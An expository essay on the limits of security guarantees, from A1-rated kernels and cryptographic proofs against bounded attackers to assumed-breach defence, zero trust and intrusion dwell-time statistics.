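Digital Equipment Corporation's kernel for its VAX computers shows what went wrong with systems designed for the highest rating, A1. The company conceived it in 1981 but did not begin full field tests until late 1989. By then, the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, the kernel did not support Ethernet networks, and many customers were moving from time-sharing to workstations. Export controls would also have interfered with foreign sales. Digital canceled the project in 1990, although its developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the manager responsible, had sat on the Anderson panel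 18 years earlier. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that canceling the kernel was a better business decision than selling it at a loss.

Honeywell brought an A1 system to market, the Secure Communications Processor, but sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. Government agencies often asked for high security and then waived the requirement because less secure products were cheaper and more modern. Low sales kept the price of secure systems high, which reduced sales further.

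The lower grades also had problems. Companies and government evaluators disagreed about what the criteria meant, and a 1988 forum entry defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Companies wrote extensive design documents that their own programmers did not use. Commercial customers did not need military classifications, and banks worried more about people altering data than about people reading it. In a Navy experiment, a message system built on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable. In a network, it was not always clear what should count as a user and what should count as a file.

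An international scheme replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Around the same time, people who looked for flaws in commercial products found that officially evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. That is a serious failure for the scheme, but it is weak evidence about A1 because so few products had reached that level.

### Schell's dissent

Logic rules out a general test for every access-control system and any proof about what a model omits, but engineers can still prove that a small kernel obeys a stated model. Cost, delay and lack of demand stopped most of them from doing so, and those obstacles can change. Engineers have since proved that the code of a small kernel called seL4 meets its specification, and AI systems now write proofs about software. The difficulty of closing covert channels falls somewhere between these logical and practical limits.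 Giving each classification level its own computer would close the channels between programs on a shared machine, but the effort was meant to avoid buying all those computers.

Schell argued in 1979 that verified protection worked and that the Air Force was dropping it for bad reasons. The MITRE kernel had shown that engineers could build one. Adding a kernel's checks to Multics had slowed it by less than 1 percent, and demanding users at the Pentagon had accepted the result. The Air Force had completed $8 million of work, and a full prototype would have cost about $10 million more over four years. The Anderson panel had estimated that the lack of such systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, so the entire program would have cost about as much as the Air Force lost in nine weeks without them.

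He also answered the reasons that officials had given for stopping:

- *Industry would solve the problem.* Companies can rely on the law against wiretapping and sue for their losses, Schell replied, but "we cannot sue the KGB".
- *Nobody had caught an enemy agent breaking into a military computer.* The Germans had no proof during the Second World War that the British were reading their Enigma messages, and went on trusting the machine until they had lost.
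- *The probability of an attack seemed low.* A single figure for that probability can treat a planned operation as if it were a random accident.

Schell was not neutral, since he had proposed the security kernel and managed the program. "Penetration-proof" was also too strong. The mathematics covered the design of the MITRE kernel, but Schell acknowledged that confidence in the software rested more on careful engineering and testing. His claim also left out covert channels. He mentioned that a tiger team had failed to break into the kernel, but by the Anderson panel's standard that was very weak evidence that the kernel was secure.

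Schell's technical argument has held up better than his explanation of what was missing. He blamed a lack of understanding and official support, but the Orange Book later provided a good deal of support, and Schell became deputy director of the center that ran the evaluations. Companies then built A1 systems, which shows he was right about feasibility, but even the military bought few of them.

Buyers may still have needed the protection, despite the weak sales. A customer can easily see that a secure computer is slower, older and more expensive than its rival, but usually cannot see whether the rival is leaking secrets.

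## What does a claim against a bounded attacker promise?

While the effort to prove whole operating systems secure was running out of customers in the 1980s, cryptographers were developing a narrower kind of claim. Instead of listing attacks, they defined a class of attackers and claimed that none of them would succeed:

For every attacker in class C, the chance of reaching goal G is at most ε.

An attacker in such a class is called a *bounded attacker* because an attacker model limits what the attacker can do. The word "every" covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they need only abilities that the model includes. Engineers now make claims of this form about ciphers, network protocols, smart cards, nuclear plants and the misuse of AI models.

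The engineer no longer has to find every attack, but still has to list every attacker ability that matters. That list is much shorter than a list of attacks, and other people can read and object to it.

### A guessing game for ciphers

In May 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway Island. They had the base there announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon decoded a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack, because the Americans got the Japanese to encrypt a text the Americans had chosen.

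A good cipher should withstand this, and cryptographers define "withstand" with a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee picks a secret key at random and flips a coin to get a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages and gets back their encryptions.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee encrypts one of them, m₀ if *b* is 0 and m₁ if *b* is 1, and returns the result.
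4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including those of m₀ and m₁.
5. The attacker guesses *b*.

Anyone can be right half the time by guessing blindly, so the attacker's *advantage* measures how much better than that an attacker does:

Advantage = |2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1|

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one who is right 51 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A cipher is secure in this sense if every attacker who computes for at most *t* steps and asks for at most *q* encryptions has an advantage of at most a tiny ε.

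The claim is strong because the attacker only has to tell two messages apart to win the game. If encrypted messages revealed anything about their contents, such as the first letter, an attacker could submit two messages that differ in that respect and win. Length is the one exception, because the rules require the two messages to be equally long.

Many ciphers fail this test because they always turn the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker asks for the encryption of m₀ in step 4, compares it with the referee's answer from step 3, and wins with an advantage of 1. To pass, a cipher has to include something in each encryption that changes every time.

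One way to do this for a 128-bit message is to choose a fresh random 128-bit number *r* and feed *r* and the key into a scrambling function F. The sender adds the output to the message bit by bit as a mask, and sends *r* along with the result. Anyone with the key can compute the same mask and remove it.

Suppose for a moment that the masks are truly random. The attacker then learns nothing about the message in step 3 unless its *r* also came up in one of the other *q* encryptions, which has a probability of at most q/2¹²⁸. Even after a trillion encryptions, that is about one in 3 × 10²⁶. The real masks come from F, so the full bound has a second term:

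Advantage ≤ q/2¹²⁸ + 2δ

Here δ is the largest advantage that an attacker with about the same resources could have in telling F's outputs from random numbers. The proof of the bound is a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any attacker who beats the bound into one who can tell F's outputs from random numbers with an advantage greater than δ. This contradicts the definition of δ.

The reduction is a theorem, but nobody has proved that δ is small for any function in practical use. Cryptographers believe it is small for the best functions because many skilled people have tried to break them and failed. Failed attacks still matter as evidence, but they now target a single small function that everyone can study, and thousands of products can rely on the result.

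The limit on computing time is also essential, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A machine that tried a billion billion 128-bit keys a second for a year would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding the right one.

The attacker's only goal in this game is to learn something about a message. An attacker can still easily change a message under this scheme, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. In the usual computer code for text, the digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit, so someone who knows where the amount is can turn "PAY $100" into "PAY $900" without learning the key. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only attempts to learn about a message. Cryptographers have stronger games for attackers who alter ciphertexts, and a designer has to know which game matches the product.

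### An attacker who owns the network

Good ciphers are not enough if people exchange encrypted messages carelessly. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, redirect and replay every message, and can also be an ordinary user with whom others are willing to communicate. The attacker can do anything except break the ciphers, which the model treats as perfect.

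Dolev and Yao gave a simple example. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Alice sends Bob her name and an encrypted message M. As a receipt, Bob sends M back, encrypted for the person named as the sender. An attacker, Zoe, intercepts Alice's message, replaces Alice's name with her own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts M for Zoe, who can decrypt it.

Putting Alice's name inside the encryption stops the attack. Dolev and Yao showed that adding a second layer of encryption around M, which might seem safer, makes the exchange insecure again. Zoe uses the whole intercepted message as the inner layer of her own message to Bob. Bob removes the encryption and returns the contents to her. After one more such exchange, Zoe has M.

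Few people would have listed that attack in advance. With the Dolev–Yao model, analysts don't have to, because they list the attacker's basic moves and check every combination. Dolev and Yao gave an efficient algorithm that does this for a restricted family of exchanges, and researchers have since built programs that analyze much more complicated ones. As with access-control systems, no algorithm works in every case.

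### Scoring attackers and guarding reactors

Cryptographers can state an attacker's limits as a number of computing steps. Most products also face attackers with soldering irons, stolen manuals or help from insiders. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, combines such resources into a score called *attack potential*. Evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points.

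In an imaginary example, an expert with only public documents spends three weeks using specialized equipment to work out how to read an electronic door lock's master key through its repair port. Using the method on an installed lock takes a few hours beside the door. The expert then publishes a program that lets anyone with some technical skill read the key in an afternoon with a laptop. The table applies the general scale in the scheme's 2022 evaluation manual to the attack before and after the program is published.

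| Factor | Scale | First attack | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 4 | 0 |
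| **Total** | | **15** | **4** |

A total of 0 to 9 counts as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high. The first attack requires a moderate attacker. If no working attack has a lower total, the lock resists attackers only up to enhanced-basic. After publication, the lock gets no rating, even though the lock itself hasn't changed.

Adding the points is a crude method that can give very different attackers the same score. A layman who works for more than six months scores 19, and so does a team of experts (8) with sensitive design documents (7) and specialized equipment (4) who need only a day. The score also provides less assurance than the cryptographers' bound, because the evaluators have not considered every possible moderate attacker. They searched for attacks for a limited time and scored the ones they found, so their claim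 about a whole class of attackers is based on those particular attacks.

Nuclear regulators describe the attacker more concretely, in a *design basis threat* that sets out the adversaries a site's protection must be able to defeat. The American version for power plants includes well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed", who may come in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. A mock attack force tests each plant's guards at least once every three years.

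The description also determines who is responsible for what. Under a rule from 1967, plant owners do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because that is the government's job. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the design basis threat in 2007, it likewise left out deliberate attacks by large aircraft and relied on other agencies to prevent them. A plant can therefore meet the requirement and still be exposed to known kinds of attack.

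The commission has moved the boundary after frightening events. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, after a man drove a station wagon through the gate at Three Mile Island and terrorists set off a truck bomb at the World Trade Center. Cost can influence the boundary too. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The office said this gave the appearance that the staff had considered what plants could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might bring. A regulator has good reason to consider cost, but it shouldn't hide that decision in a description of attackers, which readers will take for an estimate of the danger.

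### Attacks from outside the model

A proof against a bounded attacker can be correct and still fail to protect anyone. Three well-known cases failed for different reasons.

The first is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Engineers proved its code correct, and *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) reports that it has about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 its developers also proved that one program cannot learn another's secrets unless the security policy allows it. A few years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack on the processors that run such software.

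Spectre exploits the way processors save time by predicting the result of a check and continuing before it finishes. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading from that position. The attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then requests a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. The processor reads the byte and may use it to choose which of 256 memory locations to load next. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the contents of the loaded location remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

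Böhme describes Spectre as violating seL4's confidentiality guarantee. Spectre did violate confidentiality in the everyday sense, but it did not disprove the theorem. The researchers who proved it had stated that it did not cover timing channels, which had already troubled kernel designers in the 1970s. They knew about this gap, but not how much information an attacker could get through it.

The second case is WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for years. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it anyway with an attack known as KRACK, described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017).

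When the device receives the third message, it sends the fourth and then installs the key. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point receives no reply and resends the third. The device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. WPA2 encrypts with masks much like those in the guessing game, but it uses a counter instead of a random *r*, so resetting the counter makes the masks repeat. Adding two ciphertexts made with the same mask cancels the mask and leaves the sum of the two messages, so an attacker who knows or guesses one message can read the other.

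A Dolev–Yao attacker can block and replay messages, so the attack required no unexpected abilities. The proof's description of the device was incomplete. It covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when the device installs the key or what happens if it installs it twice. Vanhoef and Piessens noted that the attack does not contradict the proof, since the key stays secret throughout.

In the third case, SIKE, the assumption behind the proof failed. SIKE was a method for agreeing on keys, designed to resist future quantum computers. In July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, chose it for further study as a possible standard. Less than four weeks later, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour, on one core of an ordinary processor. The reduction was still valid, but it showed only that breaking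 SIKE was as hard as a certain problem about elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied that problem for eleven years before it turned out to be easy. In the terms of the guessing game, δ was close to 1, so the bound gave no guarantee.

A milder version of this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's AI models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems.

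The three failures called for different responses. Limiting timing leaks in seL4 required changes to processors and software. Makers of Wi-Fi devices could keep WPA2 and issue an update that stops a device from resetting the counter. Nobody could repair SIKE, and its designers told people to stop using it.

### A weaker assumption, but the same standards

Assumptions can also fail in part. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to solve a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. The standards use structured versions of LWE, in which the numbers follow a repeating algebraic pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and computation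 faster, but an attacker could also exploit it.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Cryptographers had believed that solving such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the size *n* of each structured component. If the number of components is fixed, the new algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps for some constant *c*, which is far faster than exponential time for large enough *n*.

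An invented example shows why "large enough" matters. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n). At n = 256, the new attack is far slower, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the old one, but at n = 4,096 it is far faster, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

Both standards stay well below the sizes at which the new attack beats older ones, because they keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. A panel of 21 cryptographers reviewed the result, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the new attack on even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. In *Answering your questions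 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) recommended that people who already use the standards do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

The result thus refutes a general belief about how fast security grows, which was one of the reasons for trusting the specific claim that nobody can break ML-KEM at its actual size. The specific claim still stands. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards.

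The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) drew a harsher conclusion in *Now It Can Be Told*, written shortly before the paper appeared. He said that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked why the standards did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The Cryptography Incident Review Group is more cautious and limits the scope to some versions of the problems. The evidence favors Aaronson on the design question, because the attack depends on the structure, Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other findings strengthened the case for using them.

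Confidence in the structured problems had partly come from other proofs. A 2012 paper by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for one of them, but only if certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard. Such a proof can justify only as much confidence as people have in its assumption, and the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argues that no expert today would advocate relying on this assumption.

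The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer operations. It also wants designers to prepare in case an assumption fails. They should choose the highest practical security level, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all, and build products that allow a failed scheme to be replaced quickly. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup.

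Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new standards. The companies are withholding the details. The National Security Agency gave operators a list of algorithms to look for, from which Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

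If Valsorda is right, people took too much reassurance from years of failed attacks by human experts, because those failures were evidence about attackers with human methods and time. An attacker model that limits computing steps covers AI systems in principle, since they also need computing steps. But the belief that no attacker within the limit knows a good enough algorithm was always a judgment based on who had searched for one.

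### Can a proof cover a real system?

Cormac Herley, who argued that claims about necessary defenses are unfalsifiable, and the computer scientist Paul van Oorschot think such failures reflect a basic confusion. Their 2017 paper, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, separates two kinds of knowledge. Deductive statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, follow with certainty from axioms, so no observation can refute them and they guarantee nothing about the physical world. Inductive statements, such as "all swans are white", describe the world, but the next observation may prove them wrong.

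A security proof is deductive, but only inductive evidence can show whether a real computer matches the model in the proof. Herley and van Oorschot, whom Böhme quotes, conclude that there is "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks.

Calling the assumptions reasonable doesn't help much either. Newton's formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum. As Herley and van Oorschot point out, that assumption works well near the ground for a brick and badly for a feather, and one has to measure to know which case applies. Physicists can do this by dropping the object, but a security engineer often has no comparable measurement, because a year without break-ins may just mean that nobody capable tried.

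Böhme accepts that a proof about a model does not automatically hold for the real system, but he denies that the gap is permanent. He borrows from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how mathematicians improve theorems by finding counterexamples and then refining the definitions. Böhme proposes the same routine for software:

1. Prove that the system has the desired properties, under stated assumptions.
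2. Attack the real system despite the proof.
3. If an attack works, find out which assumption, property or rule of reasoning let it through, and change the formal model until the flaw shows up there.
4. Fix the system, prove it secure in the new model, and attack again.

This resembles penetrate and patch, except that people now repair the model as well as the program after an attack. A good repair rules out the most general form of the attack. The old proof, for example, could not have detected KRACK. After that attack, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a much more detailed model of WPA2 that can represent it, including the counters and the reinstallation of keys. In 2020 they published a proof that the patched protocol resists attacks of this kind.

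The routine is harder for seL4. Böhme explains that the kernel would also have to satisfy a "constant-time" property, meaning that secrets do not affect how long anything takes. To prove this, engineers have to translate the property into exact rules. One rule might forbid the processor from running ahead at a branch that depends on a secret, which would address Spectre. Another might require that secrets do not affect what is in the cache, which would address a related attack called Meltdown. These rules cover only some of the shortcuts that processors take, and manufacturers may add others, so the engineers are again making a list, this time of the ways hardware can leak secrets.

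Writing the assumptions down also shows attackers where to look. Böhme cites a study in which Bognar and colleagues examined two small security architectures that had formal proofs. They identified nine assumptions on which the proofs relied and found a way to exploit every one. A defender is still better off with the proofs than without them, because nine assumptions are few enough to check one by one and the proofs had already ruled out many other attacks.

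Böhme's routine helps engineers narrow the gap between proofs and the world, but it does not close it, as he says it does. The routine stops when nobody can find another attack, and failed attacks prove little, as Saltzer and Schroeder's booking system showed. Herley and van Oorschot are therefore right that even the last proof in the series guarantees nothing about a real machine. However, their argument doesn't rule out that later proofs are better than the first, and the history of WPA2 suggests that they can be much better.

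How much better depends on how hard people try to break the system between proofs. Böhme himself says security is partly "a function of incentive", so a system that nobody has a reason to attack may look secure until somebody has one.

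## What changes when a defender assumes a breach?

A security proof that assumes a bounded attacker is no help once an attack from outside that model has succeeded. Many defenders therefore follow the principle of *assumed breach*. They design and run a system as if some attack will succeed or already has, while still trying to keep attackers out.

### Five servers and a vote

The idea came partly from safety engineering. Engineers had long used spare components to keep systems running through accidental failures, and in the 1980s some researchers began to treat a break-in as one more kind of fault. Deswarte and Powell, in *MAFTIA concepts*, trace this work to an intrusion-tolerant file system from 1985. Their project, funded by the European Union from 2000 to 2002, covered malicious and accidental faults together.

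In *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server*, Valdes, Almgren and colleagues called "bulletproof" systems unattainable. They built a web service meant to keep giving correct answers after intruders had taken over part of it. Several servers hold the same content but run different software, so one attack is unlikely to work on all of them. A small, hardened computer called a proxy sends each request to some randomly chosen servers and passes on the answer that most of them give. If there is a tie, the proxy asks another server.

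The table shows how often a user gets a false answer when there are five servers and the ones the attacker controls all give the same false answer.

| Servers the attacker controls | Proxy first asks 1 | Proxy first asks 2 | Proxy first asks 3 | Proxy asks all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Asking more servers and taking the majority answer protects users as long as the attacker controls a minority of the servers. Once the attacker controls three of the five, voting makes things worse. Five identical servers would offer little protection, because an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it on all five, whereas accidental breakdowns seldom hit every copy at once. The backup copies that safety engineers rely on therefore work against an attacker only if they differ from each other.

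Valdes and colleagues did not try to protect secrets or stop insiders. If an attacker captures one server, the others can outvote its false answers, but they can't stop it from leaking the data it holds. Storing a secret on five servers also gives the attacker five places to steal it from.

### From the NSA to zero trust

In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the National Security Agency's work on protecting government systems, told a conference that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more." According to Securosis' *NSA Assumes Security Is Compromised*, she said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed on the agency's networks, and that its engineers had to assume no component was safe. Securosis agreed with her but found the practical problems "mind-boggling", such as how an organization could tell which parts of its own code an intruder had altered.

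Rash (2010) wrote *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* just after WikiLeaks published diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Rash blamed the leak on a failure to divide up the information. Chelsea Manning, a soldier stationed in Iraq, had no reason to read messages about Russia, but anyone who could get onto the secure network could use the system. Rash thought monitoring would probably not have caught her, because she was an authorized user.

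Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a white paper on the company's "Assume Breach" strategy. A full-time red team attacks Microsoft's live cloud systems without warning the engineers who run them. A blue team has to detect the attack, work out how far it has spread and evict the attackers, without knowing whether they are the red team or real intruders. The tiger teams of the 1970s mainly showed that they could break in, whereas these exercises also measure what happens after a break-in. Microsoft still calls prevention critical, but *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) suggested that customers consider moving resources from prevention to detection and response.

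US government guidance followed in 2020 with NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, which tells organizations to treat their own networks as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. A group called the Jericho Forum had already publicized the weakness of relying on one outer barrier in 2004, and John Kindervag had since coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) goes further and assumes that an adversary will get in and stay for a long time, perhaps without ever being detected. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other trouble. Its prologue quotes a 2011 NASA handbook in which safety engineers similarly questioned whether a thorough hazard list with a control for each entry is still enough for complex systems.

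### How defenders limit an intruder

Defenders who assume a breach combine several mechanisms:

- *Least privilege.* Each person and program gets only the access that a task requires. Under NIST's guidance this access lasts for one session, and permission to use one resource doesn't open another.
- *Segmentation.* Engineers divide the network into small zones with a checkpoint in front of each. NIST compares the alternative to an airport, where everyone who has passed security mingles freely near the gates.
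- *Continuous verification.* A program called a policy engine decides whether to allow each request. It can take into account the user, the device, the time, the location and recent behavior, and it can require a new log-in partway through a session.
- *Monitoring.* Defenders record log-ins, network traffic and changes to files, and search the records for signs of an intruder.
- *Deception.* Defenders plant decoys, such as an administrator account that no employee has any reason to use. An attempt to use it is suspicious however the intruder got in.
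- *Response and recovery.* Responders find out how far the intruder got, cut off access and restore damaged systems from clean copies.

Least privilege and segmentation limit the damage even if nobody notices the intruder. Ross and colleagues emphasize such measures because defenders can't count on detection. They also include deception, since false information can mislead an intruder the defenders never find.

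### One stolen password

Suppose that Joan, who works in human resources at a company with 2,000 employees, types her password into a fake log-in page.

On a flat network, which has no internal checkpoints, the attacker logs in remotely as Joan and can then contact every machine in the company. The attacker finds an administrator's password in an old script on a shared drive and uses it to take over the server that manages everyone's accounts, which gives access to the payroll, the customer records and the backups. Six hours after the first log-in, the attacker has copied the customer records, deleted the backups and encrypted everything else.

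The company had several chances to notice the break-in. The log-in came from an unfamiliar place, Joan's account contacted hundreds of machines, and someone used an administrator's password from her connection. But if the company watches only its outer barrier, it sees only a log-in with the right password, and it may not learn of the break-in until the ransom demand arrives.

On a segmented network with the other mechanisms in place, the same attack goes differently:

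1. The password isn't enough, because logging in also takes a code from Joan's phone and a company laptop. The failed attempt leaves a record. The attacker phones Joan, pretends to be from the help desk, and persuades her to read out the code and install a program that gives the attacker control of her laptop.
2. The attacker can now open the employee database, which Joan needs for her work. If the attacker tries to download all 2,000 records and Joan usually opens 20 a day, the policy engine can block the download and alert the blue team.
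3. Requests for customer records and backups fail at the checkpoints. Each refusal can also raise an alarm, since Joan's job never requires them.
4. The administrator's password on the shared drive is a decoy, and using it alerts the blue team immediately.

The attacker may end up with a few employee records instead of the whole company. But a patient attacker could copy 20 records a day during Joan's working hours and have all 2,000 after 100 working days without setting off an alarm. NIST acknowledges this limit with a very similar example, and expects attackers to target the accounts that already have access to what they want.

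Good measurements from real networks are scarce. In 2020 NIST found that zero trust products were not mature enough for widespread adoption and that there was no settled way to measure their success. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators on example systems for its guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. These examples show that organizations can build zero trust networks, but not how much harm the networks prevent.

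### A race against time

With assumed breach, the defender no longer needs a complete list of ways in. What matters is whether

D + C < H

where D is the time it takes to detect an intruder, C is the time it then takes to contain the intrusion, and H is the time the intruder needs to do serious harm, all in hours. At Joan's company, H was six hours on the flat network. If the blue team needs four hours to notice an intruder and three to lock the account, it loses by an hour. Segmentation might raise H to 60 hours, and the same team would then win easily. The result is the same whether the attacker got in with a stolen password or through a flaw that nobody had listed.

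Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* sets the same goal of containing a breach before the attacker can do damage or steal data. The blue team tries to shorten D and C, while least privilege and segmentation lengthen H. Prevention still matters because it reduces how often the defender has to detect and contain a breach in time.

Segmentation also reverses part of the attacker's advantage. An attacker needs only one open route to get in, but once inside has to avoid detection at every step, because the defender needs only one alarm. If each step has a 20 percent chance of triggering an effective alarm, independently of the others, an attacker who needs two steps has a 64 percent chance of staying unnoticed (0.8²), and one who needs ten steps has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰).

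Attackers are also getting faster. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that attackers now exploit a new vulnerability on average seven days before a patch is available. Even a defender who installs every patch immediately can therefore be too late.

Criminals also divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the theft or extortion. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group still needs time to do harm, but defenders no longer have hours to remove the first group before the second arrives.

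### How long intruders stay unnoticed

The best-known figures on detection come from the same investigations. They measure what security companies call *dwell time*, the number of days between a break-in and its detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The site Fixed Intel gives 146 days for 2015.

| Cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
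|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies | 122 days (median) |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies hidden access | 393 days (average) |

Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. An investigator who discovers a 393-day-old intrusion at such a company will find that the logs showing how it began were deleted about ten months earlier.

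These figures come only from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, which are not a random sample. Undiscovered intrusions can't appear in the data, which makes the median too low. If a third of all intrusions went undiscovered and outlasted the rest, the true median would be the 75th percentile of dwell times among the discovered ones. But a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never call Mandiant, which makes the median too high. Nobody knows how large either error is.

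The trend is also hard to interpret. Espionage groups, which try to stay hidden, rose from 8 to 16 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, so the increase in dwell time from 11 to 14 days doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse. A short dwell time can also reflect a failed defense. In 14 percent of all cases, and 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A ransom note can end the dwell time, but it usually arrives too late for the defender to stop the attack.

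### Detection rules are lists too

To detect an intruder, defenders have to decide in advance what one looks like. Many rules search for known signs, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a criminal's server. Defenders who use these rules still depend on an incomplete list of threats, now to find intruders inside the network. Kutscher says such signs alone are no longer sufficient, because attackers quickly change their servers and write new programs. Microsoft's red team tests the company's monitoring with a tool that automates some of its attacks, but the tool works through a list of predefined attacks that the team keeps extending.

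Kutscher recommends looking for departures from normal behavior instead. This can catch a new kind of attack, but it produces false alarms. If a company has 100,000 log-ins a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the staff get 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, and may have to find one real intrusion among them. An intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee may not trigger an alarm.

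Detection works better on a machine with a narrow job. Valdes and colleagues point out that their web servers should only answer requests, so a server that starts an outside connection has clearly been compromised. Defenders can write a short and nearly complete list of what such a machine should do, as kernel designers could list their 20 subroutines. Defenders can't write such a list for Joan, because her job changes from day to day.

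### When the layers fail together

The 11 percent chance of passing ten steps unnoticed depends on the alarms being independent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker can silence every alarm at once, for instance by taking over the server that collects the logs. The chance of staying unnoticed through ten steps rises to 38 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰), and adding more steps cannot bring it below 30 percent.

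Attackers look for such shared weak points. In 2025 Mandiant found ransomware groups attacking the systems victims needed for recovery. Some created administrator accounts that bypassed the second log-in check, and some deleted backups from cloud storage. Others attacked the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, and locked all of those computers at once. Spies installed their tools on routers and other network equipment, where ordinary monitoring programs can't run.

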